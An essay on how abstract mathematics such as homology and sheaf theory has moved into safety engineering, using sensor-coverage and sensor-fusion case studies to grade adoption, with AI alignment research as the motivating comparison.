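# How often abstract mathematics has become a usable safety engineering tool, and what that predicts for AI alignment research

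## Background: what counts as an import and how its use is graded

Engineers often find uses for theories that mathematicians developed for other reasons. Number theory is the standard example. John D. Cook, a consultant who writes about applied mathematics, pointed out in 2016 that people considered number theory strictly pure until cryptographers built on it, and that the online economy now depends on it. Engineers have also borrowed mathematics to show that a system is safe, for example that a network of sensors has no blind spot, that robots will not collide, or that a flight-control program cannot crash. Some of these methods are now routine in industry, while others have been used only in papers and simulations.

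The difference matters for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Several groups of alignment researchers are betting that some branch of abstract mathematics will eventually give guarantees about AI. How often similar bets have succeeded in engineering, and how long they took, is some evidence about what to expect.

### What safety engineers need from a method

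In Britain, a contractor that supplies the armed forces with a safety-related system typically has to produce a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires the contractor to state the assumptions and limitations that safe use depends on, justify the methods of analysis, and provide diverse evidence, so that an error in one piece does not undermine the whole argument. If a risk is tolerable, the people responsible can stop reducing it once a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If it is intolerable, they have to reduce it whatever the cost. The contractor supplies the argument, but only an "accountable person" can judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. A theorem is one piece of evidence among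 several in this process, and the person who will answer for the result has to find it convincing.

Civil aviation has rules specifically for mathematical methods. In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), Brown, Delseny and colleagues described what an industry committee was then drafting for formal methods, which prove properties of software instead of sampling its behaviour with tests. An applicant would have to use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, show that the analysis never asserts a property that may be false, and justify every assumption, including those about the range of the input data and the behaviour of the target computer. Testing the finished program is still mandatory. Brown and colleagues expected that finding errors early would offset the extra work of writing formal models, but they gave no figures.

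The limits of testing explain much of the appeal of abstract mathematics. A requirement such as "these two valves are never open together" covers every possible run of the system, which a proof can establish but a finite set of tests in general cannot. Robert Ghrist, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, has long applied algebraic topology (the study of shapes using algebra) to robots and sensors. In *Pure to Applied*, a profile in the university's alumni magazine (Hartnett, 2015), he explained the appeal by saying that once a question about a space has become algebra, "you can say without a doubt, this area is safe."

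Hartnett gives an example of how that works. A closed curve winds across a sheet of paper without crossing itself, and a person stands somewhere in the tangle. We can find out whether she is inside the curve by drawing a straight line from her to the far edge of the paper and counting how often it crosses the curve. She is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even, because each crossing switches sides and the far end of the line is outside. This answers a question about the whole curve using only the crossings along one line.

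### Imports, incumbents and alarms

An *import* is a mathematical structure that mathematicians developed for reasons internal to mathematics and that an engineer later applied, such as the number theory that protects card payments. This definition excludes much useful mathematics. *What math is waiting for the world to catch up to?* (2021), an essay in the newsletter Halfspace by a mathematically trained Google employee, recounts that Richard Hamming invented error-correcting codes in the 1950s because he was desperate to stop his punch-card programs from crashing. The finite fields behind those codes are an import, but coding theory is not, because it grew up around his problem. The essay suggests that mathematics coming before practice may be a historical anomaly, mostly from the computer age. If so, the record of imports is a poor guide to the record of mathematics in general.

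An *incumbent method* is whatever engineers already use for the same problem. For locating a car, it is satellite navigation. Ghrist suggested to Hartnett that topological reasoning could serve as a backup where tall buildings block the signal. That is a sensible place to start, since an import that only matches the incumbent gives nobody a reason to switch. Ghrist also presented the Air Force Research Laboratory with a method for tracking a target through noisy sensor data. Funding talks broke down about a month later because, by his account, the laboratory wanted proof of immediate advantages. Any buyer with a working incumbent would ask for such proof, though Ghrist attributed the laboratory's demand to a lack of interest in breakthrough research.

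The *assumption gap* is the difference between a theorem's assumptions and the facts about the deployed system. Suppose a farmer uses the crossing count to check that a flock is penned in. The count comes out odd, which means the sheep are inside the fence, but the theorem applies only to closed curves. If a panel has blown down, the sheep can walk out even though the arithmetic is correct. Somebody has to inspect the fence to rule this out, and more work on the theorem would not help.

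A method is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe, relative to its model of the system. A smoke alarm that went off at every fire would be sound, and its silence would prove that nothing was burning. A *false alarm* is a warning about a system that is in fact safe, as when the smoke alarm goes off over burnt toast. Let *U* be the set of unsafe systems and *F* the set of systems the method flags. The method is sound if *F* contains all of *U*, and its false alarms are the members of *F* outside *U*. Soundness puts no upper limit on the size of *F*, so an alarm that rings constantly is sound but useless.

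Serious methods have a milder version of the same problem. Lecturers at Texas A&M University explain that a sound program checker examines every behaviour the program can produce, plus some it can't. If the checker finds nothing bad, the program is safe, but any bad behaviour it does find may be one the program can't produce.

False alarms take up fire services' time. Fire services in England attended 251,479 of them in the year to September 2025, compared with 177,219 fires, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending September 2025* (2026). About two-thirds of these false alarms came from alarms and other equipment. False alarms also lead people to disable their smoke alarms, and UL's *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals*, guidance from an American safety-testing organisation, cites alarms set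 off by cooking as the leading reason.

Programmers behave much the same way. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), the makers of Coverity, a commercial tool that searches programs for bugs, reported that when more than about 30% of the warnings are false, people start to ignore the tool and true bugs get lost among the false ones. Coverity was deliberately unsound because its makers usually preferred fewer false alarms to more bugs found. They had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto from program-analysis researchers, says unsoundness is ubiquitous among practical tools that analyse whole programs. So a method can be very useful without a guarantee, and an import whose main selling point is soundness needs customers for whom one missed error would be catastrophic.

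### The adoption levels

An import's *adoption level* is a grade from 0 to 5 for how far it has moved into practice. The table shows Ghrist's own scale alongside it.

| Level | What has happened | Counts as | Nearest of Ghrist's stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is a theorem only | Neither | Applicable |
| 1 | The method works in simulation or on a toy program | Proof of concept | Applied |
| 2 | It works on real hardware or data | Proof of concept | Applied |
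| 3 | It does better than the incumbent in a fair comparison | Neither | No counterpart |
| 4 | People who did not invent it use it routinely | Usable tool | Implemented and adopted |
| 5 | A certifier or standard accepts it as evidence | Usable tool | No counterpart |

A case gets the highest level that public evidence supports, even if it skipped a lower one. At level 3, the method has outperformed the established one, but outsiders still do not use it.

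The word "outsiders" matters here. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* notes that in a research lab, a tool's user and builder are the same person, with the same knowledge and incentives. This was not true of Coverity's customers. One large customer called to ask why running the tool required reinstalling Linux. The tool's script had misread a directory path and moved to the top of the file system, where a routine clean-up command deleted every file on the machine. For years the team also gave up on warnings about concurrency errors, which are mistakes in how simultaneous parts of a program interact, because the errors were too difficult to explain to many users, even though they were not too difficult to find.

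Level 5 requires an institution to change its rules. In the 1992 standard for airborne software, formal methods appeared only briefly, as a possible alternative. Under its successor, DO-178C, and the supplement DO-333, applicants can get certification credit for formal methods without first justifying them as an alternative, as NASA explains in its account of a study on qualifying formal methods tools.

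Ghrist described to Hartnett the stages by which mathematics comes into use. It starts as pure mathematics that only mathematicians know. It becomes applicable when someone can see what the application could be, then applied, and finally implemented and adopted, when "people outside of mathematics are really using it." Arithmetic and calculus reached the last stage long ago. By Hartnett's account, topology had reached the applicable stage around 2005, but the actual applications still had to be worked out.

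That final stage is close to level 4, but Ghrist is describing whole branches of mathematics, where one good application can advance the branch, while the adoption levels grade a single use. His stages also don't include a comparison with the existing method. A new method can be applied, and even implemented, before anyone checks whether the old one worked just as well. Ghrist likens the stages to ice turning to water and then to gas, which makes moving through them sound like a matter of waiting. The cases are needed largely to test whether it is.

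The technology readiness levels are a well-known engineering scale for maturity, which NASA devised in 1974 to buy technologies at different stages of development. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* ends the lowest level with a peer-reviewed publication. KTN's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, a British guide to the scale, puts proof of concept at 3 and "flight proven" at 9. The scale is good for deciding whether a component is ready to fly, but it was less suited to the question here because a technology can move up the scale without beating a rival or attracting any user outside its own project.

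Routine use is arguably too harsh a test for young mathematics. The Halfspace essay describes feeling cheated by mathematicians' grand claims of applicability and asking friends and strangers what was actually in production. But it concedes that this standard is too high for guessing what will matter next, since anything that meets it is already in use. For that reason, the grading includes lower levels and the *lag*, the number of years between an import's first engineering paper and its routine use. The lag starts at the engineering paper because the mathematics may be far older. Sheaf theory, which Ghrist used for his target-tracking work, dates from the 1940s.

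### Negative results

Some very useful mathematical results prove that something people want is impossible. A program that reads past the end of an array, a numbered list of values in memory, may crash or leak data. A perfect checker would correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given program can make such a read. No such checker exists, as students at the University of Maryland learn, because it could be used to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve.

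A perfect checker for bad array accesses cannot exist, because we could use it to decide whether any given program ever stops. We would first guard the program's array accesses so that none of them could go wrong, then insert one deliberately bad access at each point where the program would stop. The altered program would make a bad access exactly when the original would have stopped, so checking for bad accesses would tell us whether the original stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every program.

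Nobody runs this proof on an aircraft, so it will stay at level 0, but it is still useful to engineers. It shows that any checker for arbitrary programs must sometimes raise a false alarm, miss an error or fail to finish. Engineers can therefore choose which of these failures to accept, and distrust anyone who offers a checker with none of them. The proof rules out only a perfect checker for all programs, so a checker could still work well on the programs an aircraft maker actually writes.

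### Choosing the cases

The evidence comes from eight cases. Three are imports from applied topology: homology for checking sensor coverage, sheaves for combining data from sensors that disagree, and CAT(0) cube complexes for planning robot motion. Three older ones have long been used in industry: lattice theory for checking flight software, operator theory for control systems, and type theory for machine-checked software. The last two come from alignment. One is singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry to neural networks. The other is a pair of mathematical theories of ideal agents, logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, counted as one case.

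Alignment is a useful comparison because the usual ways of arguing that a system is safe work badly on systems that learn. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming safety cases, says they have served traditional safety-critical systems well but are "floundering" on autonomous systems driven by machine learning. The Ministry of Defence accepts that with machine learning it may be impossible to trace a safety requirement through to the software that should meet it. A mathematical guarantee would be very useful here, and some alignment agendas (long-running research programmes, each with its own theory of how it will help) start from abstract mathematics in the hope of getting one. The assumption gap is likely to be wide for these systems too, because developers train them rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Meanwhile, funders have to choose among the agendas long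 before any of them has produced a tool.

These cases are not a random sample. The three older ones were chosen because industry uses them, so the share of usable tools among the six engineering cases does not measure how often imports succeed. The three topology cases are newer, and they are not independent of one another because Ghrist worked on all of them. Cases chosen this way can show how an import reaches routine use or where it stalls. Estimating how often imports reach routine use requires counts of imports that were not selected by outcome, and few such counts exist.

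## Homology: checking sensor coverage without knowing where the sensors are

Suppose an aircraft scatters a few hundred sensors over a field to detect intruders. Each sensor detects movement within a fixed distance and has a short-range radio but no satellite receiver, so nobody knows where it landed. The owner wants to know whether the sensors together cover the whole field.

A list of which sensors are in radio contact can sometimes determine whether they cover a region, even when their locations are unknown. Ghrist and Muhammad presented this idea to engineers in 2005 in *Coverage and Hole-Detection in Sensor Networks via Homology*. A year later, de Silva and Ghrist gave a longer treatment with proofs in *Coordinate-Free Coverage in Sensor Networks with Controlled Boundaries via Homology*. Both papers use homology, an algebraic way of counting the holes in a shape, which dates from roughly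 the 1930s. De Silva and Ghrist remarked that, apart from the simulations, they could have written their paper in the middle of the twentieth century.

### From radio links to a count of holes

The method starts from the *communication graph*, which has a point for each sensor and an edge between any two sensors within radio range of each other (the communication radius, *r*_b). The software then fills in a triangle wherever three sensors are all in range of one another, a solid tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on for larger groups. The result, called the *Rips complex*, lists the groups of sensors that are mutually in range, so the software can build it without coordinates.

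Each triangle represents a patch of ground that the sensors fully cover, if the sensing radius *r*_c is at least *r*_b/√3. The hardest case is an equilateral triangle with sides of length *r*_b. Its centre is *r*_b/√3 from each corner, so three sensing discs of this minimum radius just meet there and cover the whole triangle.

A hole in coverage should then appear as a loop of edges that no triangles fill. To find such loops by algebra, we give every edge and triangle a direction. The boundary map ∂₁ turns an edge from A to B into the expression B − A. Around a closed loop everything cancels: (B − A) + (C − B) + (A − C) = 0. The loops are exactly the combinations of edges that ∂₁ sends to zero. The next boundary map, ∂₂, turns a triangle into the loop made of its three sides. The *first Betti number*, *b*₁, counts the independent loops that remain once we disregard those that triangles fill:

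*b*₁ = (number of edges) − (rank of ∂₁) − (rank of ∂₂)

The rank of a map is the number of independent outputs it can produce. For a connected network, the rank of ∂₁ is one less than the number of sensors.

Suppose four sensors with a radio range of 10 metres sit at the corners of a square with 10-metre sides. Neighbouring sensors are in range of each other, but the diagonals are 14.1 metres long, so there are four edges and no triangles. This gives *b*₁ = 4 − 3 − 0 = 1, which means one hole. If the sensors detect movement out to 5.8 metres, just above the minimum of 10/√3, the hole is a real gap in coverage, because the middle of the square is 7.1 metres from every sensor.

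A fifth sensor in the middle, in range of all four corners, adds four edges and four triangles, one against each side of the square. Each triangle has an outer side that the other three lack, so all four are independent. This gives *b*₁ = 8 − 4 − 4 = 0, which means the hole is gone.

### The fence

A count of zero holes is not enough by itself. Five sensors bunched together in one corner of a large field also give *b*₁ = 0, with most of the field unwatched. De Silva and Ghrist therefore put some of the sensors on the boundary as a fence. They assumed that:

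- each sensor broadcasts a unique identity number and can detect every other sensor within *r*_b;
- each sensor covers a disc with a radius of at least *r*_b/√3;
- the region is flat and in one piece, and its boundary is a single polygon with a fence sensor at every corner;
- each fence sensor knows which sensors are its neighbours along the boundary, and both are within *r*_b.

The test uses the relative homology group *H*₂(*R*, *F*), where *R* is the Rips complex and *F* is the loop of edges along the fence. The group's elements are, roughly, sheets of triangles with no loose edges except along the fence. The discs cover the whole region if the group contains a sheet α whose boundary ∂α is not zero. Requiring a nonzero boundary excludes closed surfaces, which cannot span the fence. For example, six sensors spaced evenly around a circle, each in range of all the others except the one opposite,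 produce a hollow octahedron, which has no boundary.

In the square, the four corner sensors are the fence. Adding up the four triangles, all oriented the same way, cancels each edge between the middle sensor and a corner, because that edge appears twice with opposite signs. Only the four outer sides remain, so the five-sensor network passes the test. Without the middle sensor, there are no triangles to add up, so the network fails.

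The proof works by laying the sheet on the real field, with each triangle's corners at the true positions of its sensors. The sheet may fold over itself, but its edge runs around the boundary of the field, so it cannot miss any point inside. The discs cover the ground under every triangle, so they cover every point inside the fence.

The sensors in the sheet are therefore enough on their own, and the owner can switch off the rest to save their batteries. De Silva and Ghrist tried this on a simulated network of 212 sensors. The network passed the test, and the sheet used 101 sensors, so the other 111 could be switched off.

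### False alarms and real radios

If the sensors in the four-sensor square could instead detect movement out to 7.5 metres, which is 0.75 of the communication radius, their discs would cover the whole square, because its middle is 7.1 metres from the corners. But the radio links would be the same, so *b*₁ would still be 1 and the network would still fail the test. The test is sound, but it raises false alarms, so a failure doesn't prove that there is a gap in coverage. De Silva and Ghrist warned that a network that "just barely" covers its region will probably fail.

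This particular false alarm has a remedy. De Silva and Ghrist proved that a loop of *N* sensors encloses no gap if their sensing radius is at least *r*_b/(2 sin(π/*N*)). With a radio range *r*_b of 10 metres, that is 7.1 metres for a loop of four and 10 metres for a loop of six. An engineer with 7.5-metre sensors can therefore have the software fill in loops of four as well as triangles, and the square passes. Alternatively, the sensors can run at low power, and only those around a suspected hole need to extend their reach. Some false alarms remain. De Silva and Ghrist drew a network that covers its region at the minimum sensing radius and still fails the test, although a small shift in the sensors would open a real hole.

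The assumption gap is more serious, because real radios do not reach equally far in all directions. De Silva and Ghrist called their assumptions about symmetric ranges "physically unrealistic". One kind of error, a missed link between sensors, can cause false alarms but cannot hide a gap in coverage. If a wall blocks the signal between two sensors that are in range, the complex loses an edge and perhaps some triangles, but any sheet that still spans the fence remains good evidence of coverage.

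Errors in the other direction are dangerous. If signals sometimes carry 15 metres instead of 10, the software may fill in a triangle too large for its three discs to cover, and the network could pass with a gap in the middle. To be safe, the engineer has to set *r*_b to the longest distance any signal might travel, which raises the minimum sensing radius from 5.8 to 8.7 metres. De Silva and Ghrist acknowledged that this is wasteful. The radio links also can't reveal a sensor whose detector has failed while its radio still works, so somebody has to check for that separately.

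The fence is also hard to place without knowing where the sensors are. *Coverage in sensor networks via persistent homology* (de Silva and Ghrist, 2007) presents a version that does not need a carefully placed one. Each sensor only has to detect when it is near the boundary and distinguish strong signals from weak ones that carry at least √10 (about 3.2) times as far. The software uses the weak signals to rule out false sheets. For example, four sensors near the boundary, all linked to a fifth, can form a small sheet that spans only their own ring. Adding the weak links fills in the ring, and the false sheet no longer counts. A sheet that survives this step guarantees coverage except in a strip along the boundary, but the sensing radius has to be at least 0.71 of the strong signal's range, up from 0.58 with the fence.

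### Two decades of simulations

The 2006 test needed a central computer to collect data on every radio link, and its inventors wanted a version the sensors could run themselves. Several groups have since produced one. In simulations for *Homology-based Distributed Coverage Hole Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013), a distributed algorithm located about 99% of the holes in about 99% of cases. Wang, Lu and Martins distributed the work for the Čech complex, a more accurate relative of the Rips complex that records which sensing discs actually overlap. In their simulations, their method was about as accurate as a centralised version and needed much less communication. However, building a Čech complex requires information about distances or positions, and the Rips complex was attractive because it does not.

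Coverage is harder to check when the sensors move. Even if no gap lasts long, an intruder might slip from one to the next undetected, following what is called an *evasion path*. De Silva and Ghrist's 2006 paper includes a test that rules out evasion paths in many networks by joining up the Rips complexes from successive moments. Adams and Carlsson then showed, in *Evasion Paths in Mobile Sensor Networks* (2013), that no method using radio links alone can decide every case. As with the halting problem, engineers can stop looking for a method that does. For sensors moving on flat ground, Adams and Carlsson could decide every case by also recording the order in which each sensor's neighbours lie around it, together with a structure called the alpha complex, which is harder to measure than the Čech complex. Whether the Čech complex would be enough instead was still an open question when *Time-Varying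 Spaces and Mobile Sensor Networks* (2023) appeared.

The US Army Research Laboratory studied how to switch off spare sensors in *Greedy Sparse Approaches for Homological Coverage in Location-Unaware Sensor Networks* (Moore, 2017), which considers places where an enemy jams or fakes satellite positioning. Moore compared three ways for a sensor to work out locally whether the network can spare it. The most direct computes whether removing the sensor would open a hole among its neighbours. Strong collapsing, which needs less computation, switches off a sensor if another sensor is connected to it and to all its neighbours. The third method checks whether removing the sensor would change the Euler characteristic, which is the number of points minus edges plus triangles, and so on. Moore had no proof that this third method is safe, but it never opened a hole in the simulations.

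Moore simulated 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, with 18 to 30 sensors inside a square and eight on its boundary. With 18 interior sensors, strong collapsing found a smallest possible set 23.5% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the other two methods. With 30, the figures fell to 8% and 17%. But strong collapsing took orders of magnitude less computing time than the direct method. These comparisons are useful to a designer, but they are not evidence about real radios, because every simulated radio had exactly the same circular range and every network already satisfied the theorem's assumptions.

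Work on homology and coverage continues. *A Differentiability Framework for Zigzag Persistent Homology via Linear Interpolation* (Ferrari, Bannwart and Biagetti, 2026) simulates 16 fixed sensors in a grid with nine holes, each the four-sensor square from the example above. Three robots move for 30 time steps to cover the holes in turn. The longest-lasting hole stayed open for a median of 9.4 steps when the optimiser penalised long-lasting holes, compared with 21.3 when it ignored the topology. *Distributed Harmonic-Covariance Feedback for Hole Closure in Planar Robot Swarms* (Liu and Bhattacharya, 2026) uses homology to steer a swarm of 60 simulated robots, which closed two holes in 9.9 seconds. One computer did all the calculations, with no message delays, and the paper lists a truly distributed implementation among the next steps. It also cites Rysz, Pardalos and Mehta, who in 2025 applied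 homology to repairing the coverage of sensor networks on farms.

Both 2026 methods use positions. Ferrari and colleagues optimise the robots' coordinates, and Liu and Bhattacharya's robots need the distance and direction of their neighbours. Homology is still useful there because it turns "close the holes" into a quantity that a computer can reduce. But it no longer makes up for missing locations, which was the original reason to use it.

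None of these papers describes a trial of the coverage test on physical sensors, and no deployed network is known to rely on it. One may exist, since armies do not publish everything they try. The closest report from hardware is about flying robots that use topology for a different task, exploring and mapping buildings. Vijay Kumar, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hartnett, without giving figures, that topological algorithms had helped him make these robots smaller, smarter, faster and cheaper, partly because they could do without expensive sensors such as GPS.

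### Who paid for it

A general shortage of money does not explain the lack of trials, because military funders have been paying for this kind of mathematics for about twenty years. According to Hartnett, Ghrist was a principal investigator on more than $20 million of grants from military organisations in the decade to 2015, including the Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. That total is for all his military grants, and coverage was only one of his subjects. DARPA supported both Ghrist and his co-author on the 2006 paper, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported Liu and Bhattacharya.

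Ghrist's failed talks with the Air Force Research Laboratory suggest that the difficulty lay in proving immediate advantages, as the lab wanted. After he presented his target-tracking method there in March 2015, Air Force scientists asked in a follow-up call how it would apply to the real world. Ghrist later told Hartnett that it takes half a dozen such meetings to find "one person who cares about breakthrough research as opposed to number-crunching."

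He is right that few new methods can show an immediate advantage, and that a funder who insists on one will end up with small improvements to existing methods. But the question about the real world was fair. The coverage test was ten years old by then and had no published field trial either. A trial with a few dozen sensors would presumably have cost a small fraction of $20 million.

### What the test competes with

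The established way to check coverage is to find out where the sensors are. De Silva and Ghrist wrote in 2007 that the coverage problem is "trivial" once the locations are known, as they are for mobile phone masts. A computer can then draw the discs and look for gaps, with no fence and no false alarms. Anything that makes locations easier to get therefore reduces the need for the test. Examples include a satellite receiver in each sensor, an installer who marks each one on a map, and methods, already available in 2006, that work out a whole network's positions from a few known ones.

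The locations do not have to be exact. If every recorded position is within 2 metres of the sensor's true position and the sensors reach 7.5 metres, an engineer can draw discs of radius 5.5 metres around the recorded positions. Each disc lies inside the area its sensor actually covers, so if the discs cover the field, the sensors do too. This check is also sound, and it is much easier to explain to whoever has to approve the system.

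An owner can also buy more sensors. If they fall evenly at random, established formulas give the likely coverage for a given density. The formulas don't guarantee coverage, and real sensors may not fall evenly, but the estimate will be enough for many buyers. Extra sensors also help the homological test, because a denser network has more triangles. The test is therefore most likely to pass when there are sensors to spare and the owner has least reason to worry. In a crowded network, its best use may be the one Moore studied, choosing which sensors to switch off.

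The remaining users for the homology test are those who have no usable sensor positions, cannot rely on deploying many sensors, and need a guarantee of coverage. Moore's case of jammed satellite signals fits that description, though perhaps not many others do. Neither de Silva and Ghrist nor Moore compared the test's performance with that of a network that has rough positions.

The coverage test therefore gets adoption level 1. It has sound theorems, free software for the calculations, and many successful simulations, but no known trial on real hardware or data. It has no lag to report because it is still not in routine use 21 years after the first engineering paper. A field trial with ordinary radios would raise it to level 2. To reach level 3, it would have to outperform the shrunken discs.

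## Sheaves: combining data from sensors that disagree

The coverage test uses only information about which sensors are in radio contact. Most sensors also take measurements, and two sensors that measure the same thing rarely agree exactly. Sheaf theory can be used to record which readings should match and calculate how far they are from matching.

### Two altimeters

Suppose a drone carries two altimeters, one reading 100 metres and the other 340 feet. Multiplying the second reading by 0.3048 converts it to 103.6 metres, so the altimeters disagree by 3.6 metres.

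A *cellular sheaf* does the same bookkeeping for a whole network. It starts from a graph, with a node for each sensor and an edge between any two sensors whose readings we can compare, and adds:

- a vector space at each node, which holds the readings that the sensor could give;
- a vector space at each edge, which holds readings in a form that suits both sensors;
- a *restriction map* from each node to each of its edges, which is a linear function that does the conversion.

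For the altimeters, all three spaces are the number line. The restriction map multiplies by 1 for the first altimeter and by 0.3048 for the second. A *global section* is a set of readings, one per sensor, that agree on every edge after conversion. The pair (100 m, 328.1 ft) is a global section, but (100 m, 340 ft) is not.

On each edge, the *coboundary map* δ subtracts one converted reading from the other. Here δ(*a*, *b*) = 0.3048*b* − *a*, which comes to 3.63. Following δ by its transpose gives the *sheaf Laplacian*, *L* = δᵀδ:

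*L*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* − 0.3048*b*, 0.3048 × (0.3048*b* − *a*))

The result is zero exactly when the readings form a global section. Otherwise, subtracting a small multiple of it from the readings brings them closer to agreement. For the altimeters it is (−3.63, 1.11), so the subtraction raises the first reading and lowers the second. Repeating this step, which is called sheaf diffusion, brings the readings into agreement at 103.3 metres and 339.0 feet.

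That compromise is close to the second altimeter's reading only because of the units. Diffusion finds the global section with the smallest sum of squared changes, and it counts a change of one metre and a change of one foot as equally large. Closing the gap takes a smaller numerical change to the reading in metres, so that reading moves more. If the second altimeter had also reported in metres, the compromise would have been halfway between the two readings, at 101.8 metres. The drone's height doesn't depend on the units, so an engineer has to decide how much to trust each altimeter, which the sheaf doesn't specify.

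The *consistency radius* is the smallest error we would have to tolerate to call all the readings consistent. A height of 101.8 metres is 1.8 metres from each converted reading, and any other height is farther from at least one of them. The radius is therefore 1.8 metres, half the gap between the readings. In a larger network, the largest disagreement determines the radius.

### Canonical, but is it more accurate?

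In *Sheaves are the canonical data structure for sensor integration* (2016), the mathematician Michael Robinson argued that sheaves are the natural structure for this job, rather than one convenient notation among many. He listed six conditions that he thought any system for combining sensors should meet:

1. The things that the sensors observe form a set.
2. Any two possible readings of the same kind have a distance between them.
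3. The groups of things with related readings form a topology, which means roughly that overlaps and unions of groups are also groups.
4. Each sensor assigns a space of possible readings to a group.
5. Fixed, continuous functions reduce the readings for a group to readings for any smaller group inside it, with the same result in one step or several.
6. Readings that agree wherever their groups overlap fit together into exactly one reading for the combined group.

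Anything that meets all six conditions is a sheaf by definition, so an engineer who accepts them is already using a sheaf, even if she has never heard of one. Most of the conditions are mild, though Robinson called the third "a true limitation", and real systems can break the sixth. For example, an airline might keep one table of passengers' flights and another of their frequent-flyer miles, and match them by name. If two passengers are called Bob, the airline may credit one Bob's miles to the other. Robinson, who has a common name, reported from experience that some airlines fail the sixth condition.

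This is a good argument for the generality of sheaves. A sheaf can hold text, images and compass bearings together, and the same algorithms work on all of them. But the argument gives no reason to expect better accuracy. If every reasonable way of combining sensors is a sheaf, then the inaccurate ways are sheaves too, including the one in which the choice of feet or metres affected the drone's height.

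Robinson did test accuracy, in a simulated search for a crashed airliner. The data came from a flight plan, air traffic control, two radio direction finders and a satellite image. He looked for the global section nearest to all the data and compared it with dead reckoning, which extrapolates from the last known position and velocity. He reported these figures, in kilometres:

| Simulated case | Consistency radius | Error of dead reckoning | Error of nearest global section |
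|---|---|---|---|
| Small random errors | 15.7 | 16.1 | 2.01 |
| One direction finder also off by 2° | 11.6 | 17.3 | 8.38 |
| Wrong velocity as well | 152 | 193 | 74.4 |

The large reported improvement is over a weak baseline, because dead reckoning made no use of the satellite image. In the first two cases, the object detected in that image was about 3 and 5 kilometres from the crash, so going to look at it would have worked about as well as the sheaf. The reported errors also don't match Robinson's printed coordinates. By those coordinates, dead reckoning missed by about 32 kilometres in the first case and the sheaf by about 43, and the sheaf also did worse in the other two cases. A mistake in the tables may explain the mismatch, but as they stand, the tables can't show that the sheaf was more accurate.

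The consistency radius had a mixed record as a warning. It jumped to 152 kilometres when the velocity was wrong. But it fell from 15.7 to 11.6 kilometres when one direction finder became biased, because the random errors also differed between the two cases. Only the breakdown by sensor pointed to the faulty direction finder.

### Bears in Asheville

In *A Sheaf Theoretical Approach to Uncertainty Quantification of Heterogeneous Geolocation Information*, Joslyn, Charles and colleagues (2020) applied the method to real data from a field experiment with black bears in Asheville, North Carolina. They used 12 sets of data from GPS collars. Six came from dummy collars that the team had hung from trees around the city, and six came from three female bears. One bear was tracked three times, one twice and one once.

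In each two-hour session, a researcher drove around looking for the collar and stopped 16 times to take readings. There were four sources of data:

- the collar's own GPS, which recorded its position every 15 minutes;
- a handheld radio receiver, which gave the researcher's position and the direction and rough distance of the collar;
- a GPS unit in the vehicle, which gave latitude and longitude in degrees and altitude in feet;
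- a written note of the nearest landmark or road junction.

Three of these locate the researcher and two locate the bear (the radio receiver does both). The restriction maps put the readings into common units. One converts feet to metres, as with the altimeters, another looks up the written note in Google Maps, and a third adds the radio's direction and distance to the researcher's position to get the bear's position.

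The consistency radius shrank over most sessions. The readings of the researcher's position showed no such trend, so the improvement came from the readings of the bear's position. They improved because the radio is less accurate at long range and the researcher was getting closer to the bear.

The team also used a method called the *consistency filtration* to break the radius down by sensor, raising the tolerance from zero and noting when each group of sensors came into agreement. About five minutes into the session with bear N024, all the sensors on the researcher agreed at a tolerance of 20.35 metres. The radio and the collar did not agree about the bear until the tolerance reached 464.5 metres, which was therefore the consistency radius. Joslyn and colleagues measured disagreement by standard deviation, which for two readings is half the gap, so the radio and the collar placed the bear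 at points 929 metres apart. The filtration identified this conflict immediately, but could not determine which of the two was wrong.

For comparison, the team ran a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that predicts how a target will move and corrects the prediction with each new reading, giving more weight to more reliable sensors. For the same bear, the filter estimated that the radio's error had a standard deviation of 664 metres, compared with 16 for the collar and 28 for the written notes. It also put the error of the radio receiver's own GPS at 3 centimetres, which is not credible for a handheld unit, and the error of the vehicle's GPS at 91 metres. The filter had apparently treated one sensor as nearly exact and attributed the disagreement to the other.

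Joslyn and colleagues describe the two methods as broadly in agreement, and both methods single out the radio. But 464.5 metres is half the gap between two sensors at one moment, while 664 metres is a typical error over a whole session. Neither figure measures how far an estimated position was from the true one. The team had hung the dummy collars itself and could have used them to measure that distance, but it published no such comparison. So the experiment cannot show which method locates a bear more accurately.

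The paper did illustrate Robinson's argument well, and he was one of its authors. Once the data shared a coordinate system, the equations linking the Kalman filter's readings to the positions of the bear and the researcher matched the sheaf's restriction maps, up to a choice of sign. The filter's possible states were exactly the sheaf's global sections. The statisticians had built a sheaf without meaning to, as the six conditions imply they would.

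The team concluded that the sheaf "carries more information" because, unlike the linear filter, it remains valid before anyone converts the data. This advantage seems small, since even with the sheaf the team still had to convert each written note using Google Maps before comparing it with a GPS reading.

The consistency filtration is more useful. It showed which sensors were in conflict at each moment without estimating parameters or assuming how errors are distributed. The team found these conflicts harder to see in the filter's output. However, the filter follows movement over time, which this sheaf did not, and gives a margin of error for each position, so an engineer could reasonably run both.

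The main safety weakness of a consistency check is that sensors can agree and all be wrong. If ice blocks the air inlets of both altimeters, they may report the same false height, which would make the consistency radius zero. The check is therefore not a sound test of whether the height is right, and better mathematics cannot make it one. Engineers have to choose sensors that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

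### Looking for users

*Dynamic sensor fusion using local topology* (Henrich, Robinson and colleagues, 2018) reported that sheaf-based fusion outperformed state-of-the-art methods. If an independent comparison confirmed this, sheaves would be at adoption level 3. No independent comparison is known, and the team that reported the result includes the method's main advocate.

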